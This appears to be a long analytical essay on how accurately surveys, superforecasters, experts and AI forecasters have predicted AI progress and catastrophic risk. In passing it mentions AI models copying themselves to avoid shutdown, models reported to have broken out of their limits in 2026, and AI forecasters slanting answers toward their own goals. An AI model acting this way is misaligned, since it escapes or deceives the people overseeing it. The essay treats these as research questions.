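The researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, also rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. In 2023, that share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the version, so the results don't establish a 13-point rise.

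### A mathematics problem due in 2054

One milestone in the 2024 survey was solving a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the researchers' median date for this at about 2054. Todd writes about AI and sits on the panel for LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey.

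In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and that could take years. In October, the company published 722 more manuscripts from the same model. Many include computer-checkable proofs, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Todd writes that AI "had solved" hundreds of open problems by October, which is a stronger claim than the evidence so far supports.

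Suppose the Navier–Stokes proof holds up. A forecaster who gave a solution an even chance by 2054, with each year equally likely, would have put the chance of one by September 2026 at about 3%. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. The survey asked about dozens of milestones, so we should expect one or two to arrive this early even if the researchers were well calibrated. Scoring every milestone whose forecast date has passed would be fairer than picking the most embarrassing one.

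The forecast from LEAP's experts would look more accurate. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. That question was easier because help also counted. The panel answered it in 2025, so its members had also seen more recent progress.

Some of the LEAP respondents who gave low chances started from the base rate, as forecasting teachers recommend. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Respondents who gave high chances mostly ignored this figure or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. If the proof survives, starting from the base rate will have misled these generalist forecasters because the conditions that produced it had changed.

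### Scores that arrived a year early

Several LEAP questions about the end of 2026 can already be judged because they ask about record scores, which can't go down. The table combines Todd's account with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | About 40% by the end of 2025 |
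| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23%, well above the average in every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours; public: 3 hours | About 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Published figures for the LiveCodeBench Pro result differ, and a lower one is 33%. Either figure exceeds the forecast a year early, so the disagreement only affects how much the forecast underestimated progress.

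Todd reports that AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, but that score isn't from quite the same test the forecasters had in mind. In June, the benchmark's makers corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The 40% score at the end of 2025 came before the correction and was already higher than Todd's forecast for a year later.

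An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The research organisation METR estimates time horizons for software tasks. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, METR's longest estimate at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which Todd estimates had already reached three hours in April. Many respondents were therefore predicting for December a capability that an AI company already had.

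Staff at Anthropic had a clear insider's advantage on this question because they could have answered it by describing their own model. The panel's median expert did not have this advantage and did no better than the median superforecaster.

#### Forecasters who got 2025 about right

Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results of a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast how AI would do on five benchmarks by the end of 2025.

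| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been better than it looks. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so an honest score of 88% may not have been possible.

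Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and X account. Many were junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were closer to a group of AI enthusiasts than a cross-section of experts, yet their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Several months later, most of the LEAP panel forecast a lower score, even though their target date was a year later.

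Within the survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so the results don't suggest that people with short timelines understand AI better. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers updated the reference scores a few weeks later. Some respondents were therefore forecasting from 24%, which makes 40% much easier to reach.

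The largest error, 20 percentage points, was on Cybench, the only benchmark about security. Some respondents thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, which was a sensible argument but turned out to be wrong.

### Revenue and use

Errors in forecasts of adoption were less consistent. The same 421 people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

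Part of the error came from the question, which gave a starting figure that was too low. That figure, $4.7 billion, included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

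Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for extremely rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then, according to Todd. His own forecast may have overcorrected, since his median for the industry's leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

AI revenue has grown faster than expected. People adopted new energy technology more slowly than its falling cost would suggest, and it seemed reasonable to expect the same of AI. But revenue is only one measure of adoption, and it can grow because a few companies spend enormous sums. Most LEAP respondents also underestimated the share of work tasks that AI would assist with by the end of 2025, expecting 4% when the figure turned out to be 5.7%. That miss was much smaller in absolute terms.

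Other social effects have been smaller or slower. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one. Epoch AI's respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

LEAP's longer-term adoption forecasts will test whether this pattern lasts. The median expert expects that by 2030 AI will assist with 18% of American working hours, about four times the 2025 level, and provide daily companionship to 15% of adults.

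### What virologists and forecasters missed

The clearest case of a safety-related forecast that went wrong comes from biology. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity specialists and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030. Tests of OpenAI's o3 model indicated that AI had done so by April 2025.

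In the same study, the median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached that level of skill. By their own reasoning, specialists who had not expected the higher risk until the 2030s already faced it.

The study's test shows what a model can answer, but someone who receives a correct answer may still lack the equipment, materials or manual skill to use it. Epoch AI therefore overstates the result when it cites the study as a finding that both groups drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biology. The specialists were wrong about a test score, but whether they were also wrong about the danger depends on whether the 1.5% estimate is accurate. A year without an epidemic would be weak evidence on that question, because it would be almost as likely with a risk of 1.5% as with a risk of 0.3%.

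### Very little about harm has resolved

Four questions in the AI Digest survey come close to measuring risk. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in four areas during 2025.

| Area | Median chance of an increase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
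| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

On the three questions that resolved, the median forecast had a Brier score of 0.26 (lower is better), slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions can't establish much. The fourth could not be resolved because the company whose behaviour it measured rewrote the categories it relied on.

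Even the three questions that resolved concern how a company classified its own products. A company can raise a model's level as a precaution, before anyone has misused the model or shown that they could. None of these questions covered whether an attack happened or whom it hurt.

LEAP includes questions about damage, but those about deaths cover periods ending in 2030, 2050 and 2100. Government action could come sooner. The median expert gave a 25% chance that by 2028 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some respondents cited powers under the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026.

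LEAP's cybercrime forecasts seem to be the first due to resolve, but it won't be possible to score them when the FBI publishes its figure for 2026, presumably next year. The experts gave one forecast for slow AI progress and another for rapid progress, and because both scenarios describe the state of AI in 2030, nobody will know yet which forecast applies.

Deciding which scenario came true will also take judgement. An earlier LEAP question asked respondents to predict what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, then corrected this in *Introducing LEAP* after a blogger, titotal, explained the error. The two quantities can differ a lot. If everyone is 60% sure that progress will be slow, and the panel will agree once it sees the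 result, the share choosing the slow scenario will be close to 0% or 100%.

Most of the scored forecasts are about AI capabilities, and a few are about adoption. The only security forecasts among them cover one hacking benchmark and one company's risk level. None of the resolved questions in these studies measures how much damage AI did.

### Did company leaders do best?

Drawing on much of this evidence, Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most over the past 18 months, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders overestimated it slightly. As a rule of thumb, he suggests reading a leader's forecast of six months as six to 18 months.

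His ranking of experts above superforecasters matches the results of the 2022 tournament, but not all of LEAP's. In LEAP, the two groups gave almost identical forecasts of the time horizon for December 2026, and superforecasters expected faster progress after that. Their median date for AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters who expected slow progress in 2022 seem to have changed their minds.

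The high rating for company leaders is based on less rigorous evidence. Experts and superforecasters gave numerical answers to fixed questions, while leaders made remarks in interviews and essays, usually without probabilities. Someone had to decide afterwards which remarks to count and whether they had come true. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, with predicting in July 2025 the progress in mathematics that others missed, a forecast the critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves the credit, but almost any group can look accurate when judged by predictions that are remembered because they came true.

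Todd's rule is also lenient, since it counts a leader as nearly right when the event takes three times as long as predicted. This matters little for a six-month prediction, but at the same ratio, a three-year prediction would count as nearly right even if the event took nine years. The dates for leaders' boldest claims, about machines far more capable than people, have not yet arrived, and the vast majority of LEAP forecasts are for much less progress.

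Leaders also have an advantage as forecasters because they can influence the outcomes they predict. A chief executive who predicts that AI will soon write most of her company's software can order her staff to use it.

Most of the outcomes Todd scores depend on whether AI kept improving at the faster pace that began in 2024. These include FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and, in part, revenue. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd says that he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that AI stayed on the new one. If progress had returned to the old pace in mid-2025, the cautious forecasters would have been more accurate on all four questions, and an article like Todd's might have praised superforecasters for ignoring the hype.

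Todd was a competitor with a published case for expecting human-level AI by 2030, so he had a stake in the result, but he reports his misses. Of the five formal forecasts he scores, three fell within his range and the other two were far too slow.

### Do insiders forecast AI worst?

Experts and superforecasters have answered the same questions in only one large comparison that is old enough to score, a forecasting tournament. The experts gave more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters did to the AI results that occurred, though the two groups tied across all subjects. The public did worse than the experts, or no better, in both the tournament and LEAP.

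Insiders forecast AI progress badly, usually by underestimating it. Researchers, biosecurity specialists and LEAP's experts all made this error. Lowering their forecasts to allow for the hype that critics suspect would have made them less accurate.

The term "insider" covers people with very different access to information about AI. The AI Impacts survey chose researchers who had published papers, and Portfolio notes that staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. An academic who learns about a new model on the day of its release is an insider by the usual definition, but she knows little more than an attentive outsider about next month's benchmark scores. This may be why LEAP's experts did no better than superforecasters on the time horizon.

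Grace and colleagues warn that the people they surveyed were experts in AI, not in forecasting. The tournament partly supports this warning, because neither AI expertise nor forecasting expertise let individuals predict more accurately than a trend line fitted to past data. For AI developments since 2024, knowing which past period to extrapolate from would have helped forecasters most.

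## Can structured debate or AI forecasters correct the weaknesses?

At the end of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, AI experts still thought AI-caused extinction was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time for anyone to absorb the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried longer debate and better questions. The institute and other researchers have also tried replacing scarce human experts with language models.

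### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers chose 22 participants because they disagreed strongly about whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years.

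The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, writing to one another and talking on video calls. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
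| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimates moved by five percentage points, but persuasion did not explain the whole change. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

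Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and therefore doubt that misunderstanding explains the groups' disagreement. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics, when summarising the concerned group's position, left out its first point, that human survival requires many things to go right.

The study is weaker evidence that debate never works. The organisers picked people with extremely different views, who are probably the hardest to persuade, and the concerned group spent less than half as many hours on it as the sceptics. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also helped choose the concerned experts.

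### Where the disagreement came from

Both groups expected very capable AI this century and gave similar estimates of severe harm over a thousand years. Severe harm was a broader category than existential catastrophe and included a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The groups disagreed much more about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this disagreement to different expectations about how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

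They found that these differences rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

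Readers of the summary argued about that last difference. One pointed out that a sceptic can appeal to history, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade forecasters with excellent records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. I think the first reader is right about why the two groups argue differently. The second reader's point is weaker for AI than for other subjects, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

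Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change among trusted colleagues would signal new evidence. Updating on peers' views is sensible for each person, but it makes the members of a group less independent of one another than the group's size implies.

### What would change their minds?

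The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. The researchers compared cruxes by their value of information, a measure of how much someone should expect an answer to change her belief.

Suppose an expert gives some catastrophe a 10% chance. She thinks there is a 20% chance that testers will catch an AI copying itself to avoid shutdown before 2030. If they do, she will raise her estimate to 30%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 5%. Her numbers fit together because they average back to where she started:

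> 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

If they averaged 14% instead, she would already expect to end up at 14%, so she should say 14% today. An interviewer can use this as a quick check on anyone's conditional forecasts.

The answer has a 20% chance of moving her forecast by 20 points and an 80% chance of moving it by 5, for an average of 8 points. We can also measure its value by how much it improves her expected Brier score (lower is better), assuming her probabilities are right. The expected score for a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is now 0.09. Once she has the answer, it averages 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.08. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce it to zero, so the answer provides about 11% of the improvement that certainty would.

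An event that would greatly change a forecast can still have a low value of information if it is very unlikely to happen. If an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance would raise a forecaster's estimate to 90%, waiting to see whether it happens improves her expected score only from 0.0900 to 0.0894.

The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a question's value as a share of what an oracle would provide, though its formula gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. At least half the participants in each group had a question worth 5–10% of that or more. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned person who starts with a probability of 25% and finds an event that has a 20% chance of happening. Her probability would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

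One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the concerned. But the researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair only slightly, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

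Arithmetic partly explains why the gap persists. If both sides agree that an event has a 20% chance, each side's estimates after learning whether it happened must average, weighted by those odds, to its present estimate, so the average gap must also equal the present gap. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides also disagree about how likely the event is. Organisers who want a debate settled by 2030 should therefore look for such questions first.

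The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power, while the concerned group cared most about research on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux for both groups. This is a problem because forecasters have so far been scored mostly on their predictions of benchmark results. A follow-up could ask the sceptics whether the incidents disclosed in summer 2026, in which AI models broke out of their limits, were the kind of demonstration they had in mind.

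### Conditional trees

The debate participants had to invent their own cruxes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get cruxes from interviews. A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome and branches into earlier events that would make it more or less likely.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then to name events that would greatly change that estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how each outcome would change their estimate of the chance of extinction.

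McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these interview-based questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview-based ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The highest-rated question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, was worth 6.3% of an oracle. The next, worth 3.6%, asked whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year, or stop 5% of its voters from taking part in a national election. The best question from the websites, about success in aligning very advanced AI, was worth 0.28%.

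The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, whose users choose questions that are interesting in themselves. It also relies on eight people, all fairly sceptical about extinction, to predict their own reactions. Someone who says she would triple her estimate after a disaster may find reasons not to if one happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking these predictions as questions resolve in 2030.

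The method is expensive, and the researchers recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. It should also work for outcomes less remote than extinction. A team studying AI security could start its tree with the question of whether attacks through AI agents will cost companies more than a given amount in 2028. It would know within two years whether its early questions had been informative.

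### Panels made of language models

A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested whether language models could do the work instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model receives the question, the evidence and one of five invented personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The researchers repeat this for each persona.
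2. Each persona gives an estimate and its reasons without seeing the others.
3. A language model acting as mediator summarises the numbers and arguments without saying which persona gave them.
4. The personas revise their estimates, and the researchers combine them, usually by taking the mean or median.

SaferAI had already simulated experts for eight of its nine attack scenarios. Lorenz and Fritz checked their results more thoroughly, first against known answers and then against human panels.

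To test the panel against known answers, the researchers used three benchmarks of hacking ability. They hid one AI agent's score and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. With the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points. Most of the accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the models were using what they knew about particular AI systems.

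That is a good result, but the task was fairly easy, because estimating one benchmark score from a list of similar scores is much closer to filling in a missing value than to judging whether a criminal gang will succeed. The benchmark test also used only one round, so it can't show whether exchanging arguments improved the estimates.

The personas' ranges contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated. Human experts' ranges are also poorly calibrated, so replacing the experts with models doesn't solve the problem.

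#### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts. One was SaferAI's small pilot on malware, in which the two human groups had differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the more worried group by 5 points, and therefore from the other group by at least 11.6. Nobody knows which human group was right, so this shows only that the model gave answers a reasonable expert might give.

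In SaferAI's ransomware study, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities but further from them for open-ended quantities, such as the number of criminals. In a study of melting ice sheets, the simulated panels' median forecast of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming was about 65 mm, compared with the human experts' 120 mm. The two models' forecasts for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

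One disagreement exposed a question that was easy to misread. The ransomware study had listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, then asked about the size of the payment. Four of the five personas in each panel multiplied the two numbers first, which made their answers far too low. When the researchers reworded the question, the gap mostly closed. Organisers could run a simulated panel before any human elicitation just to find such questions, since a tired expert might make the same mistake and leave no record of it.

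Five personas are much less independent than five experts, however. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models hardly changed. If the errors of five personas have a correlation of 0.9, which is my guess, the panel is equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts. Models from different companies would add more variety than extra personas, and their first answers reflect their uncertainty better than their later ones.

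### Do AI forecasters match the best people?

AI systems now have a track record on ordinary forecasting questions, which resolve within weeks or months, but the estimates in a risk model may never be checked against outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions come from regularly published data, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller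 ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several language models.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion only later. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the bots in four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the four results could have been chance. In July 2026, Alexander estimated in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the very best people were still narrowly ahead. By November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and a Metaculus tournament.

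Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them to compare people with newer AI systems. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although teams usually do better, and they rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that the 2024 baseline becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

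Good Judgment's other complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench supplies the current price with its market questions, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that by August no forecaster on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price it was shown. That includes the superforecasters' median, so the finding doesn't show that people forecast better than AI. It matters more for AI security, where most questions have no market price to copy.

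I would accept that the best AI systems are about as good as top human forecasters on short-term questions, but I would wait for the new human round before believing they are better.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began using AI models to forecast catastrophes. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a regularly updated dashboard. AIRO reports the median forecast from the four models that score highest on a general index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, the four were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

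The main question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. LEAP, the institute's panel of human experts, answered a similar question in May and June.

| By the end of | AIRO | Median LEAP expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

AIRO's figure for the first 12 months was only 0.01%. For the cumulative risk to reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the yearly risk after that has to average about 14 times as much. In the models' forecasts, the danger apparently grows quickly. This predicted growth is more interesting than the 0.47% itself, and the institute could prompt the models to justify it.

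The median also conceals a large disagreement. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

No one will be able to check these numbers for a long time. The institute supports them by citing the AI systems' results on ForecastBench. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees some hope in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, because we can observe those losses and might learn something from them about larger ones. If AIRO did badly on events that cost a few billion dollars, we would have little reason to trust its forecasts about the end of civilisation. Doing well on the smaller events wouldn't show that those forecasts are reliable, because a billion-dollar fraud and the death of 800 million people may have quite different causes.

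### Why short-term skill may not carry over

ForecastBench barely measures how well AI systems forecast rare events, because Brier scores hardly differ between a 1% forecast and a 0.1% one. An AI system could therefore match the superforecasters on ordinary questions and still overestimate the probability of rare disasters tenfold.

The closest available test of AI forecasts about distant events is whether they agree with human judgments. In the ice-sheet study, that agreement was weakest far from known data. Human forecasters have no track record at long range either, so matching them is weak evidence that an AI forecaster is accurate.

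Answering conditional questions may be a separate skill. Alexander reports that the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before his November article, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Many of the potential uses of AI forecasters depend on conditional forecasts. One example is AIRO's estimate that the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 1.42 times as high if AI capabilities grow faster than the models predict. The answers needed to calculate the value of information are all conditional forecasts too.

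Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose a government is more likely to restrict AI models after a wave of attacks. A good forecaster will then expect more attacks in the year after a restriction than in a year without one, even if the restriction prevents some. A policymaker wants to know what the restriction causes, so the forecaster has to compare cases that are otherwise the same. AI can make thousands of these comparisons with little effort, but they are hard to check because no one can observe the same year both with and without the restriction. The institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position with one thing changed.

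Forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's claimed proof, that will be another underestimate of AI progress, made by both human and AI forecasters.

### Do the models inherit experts' errors?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Some worried that nobody had shown simulated experts to be valid, but there was also a strong desire to test them, because so few people know both AI and the particular danger. SaferAI staff, who use simulated experts themselves, co-wrote the paper.

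The paper cites a study by Selby and colleagues that found three problems when language models supply the starting probabilities for a statistical model:

- **Different models give inconsistent answers.** The fivefold spread in AIRO's forecasts for 2050 is an example.
- **They are biased towards well-documented cases.** In security, that would favour familiar attacks such as fraudulent emails over methods that no one has written about.
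- **Without ground truth, their answers are hard to validate.** Agreement with human experts is a poor substitute when the human groups disagree with one another.

Jackson and colleagues warn that AI forecasters pose a particular problem when the subject is AI risk, because they are the same kind of system as the thing being assessed. A very capable model that recognised the purpose of the questions might give answers that suited its own goals. The researchers also expect officials to be more sceptical of AI forecasts than of human ones, even where the AI is more accurate, and recommend combining AI and human forecasts.

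A simpler worry is that models repeat what experts have written. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models one of the AI Impacts survey's questions, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |
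| 241 language models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models agreed with one another far more than the researchers did, and newer models agreed more than older ones. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to surveys, forecasters, researchers or other experts. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls, and were also shaped by how companies trained the models to behave. Estimates near 10% from ten models could therefore be mistaken for a consensus, even though the models would mostly be summarizing the same argument.

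More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More capable models may understand the danger better, or they may just have been trained on different text. Kauk's data can't show which explanation is right.

The experts may be right, so a model that copies their opinions isn't necessarily copying errors. Clearer signs of inherited error are the models' overly narrow ranges and underestimates of AI progress, since human experts are known for both. But a model could also make these mistakes without having learned them from experts. Kauk suggests training models without published risk estimates and seeing whether their answers change. Researchers could also compare models' and experts' forecasts on resolved questions and measure how often both were wrong in the same direction. If they usually were, adding a model to a human panel would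 improve the pooled forecast very little.

AI forecasts can also influence experts, who will read AIRO's figures before they answer the next survey. Companies will then train new models on the results. Organisers can slow this down by asking people for their own estimates before showing them any from AI, and by publishing the two sets separately.

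## How much should decisions depend on these estimates?

Officials will also read these forecasts and must decide how much weight to give them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that they should give no weight to forecasts of human extinction. The two Princeton computer scientists reissued the essay in 2026, when such estimates had become much more prominent in public debate, and said the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

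### The case against using them

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: counting similar past events, reasoning from a theory the sceptic also trusts, and pointing to her own forecasting record.

Astronomers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no equivalent evidence for AI risk. People have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

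Forecasters' judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed for The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks predictions vary this much because "we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that we are clueless.

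A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows an event's true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% confident that the first would have the better Brier score.

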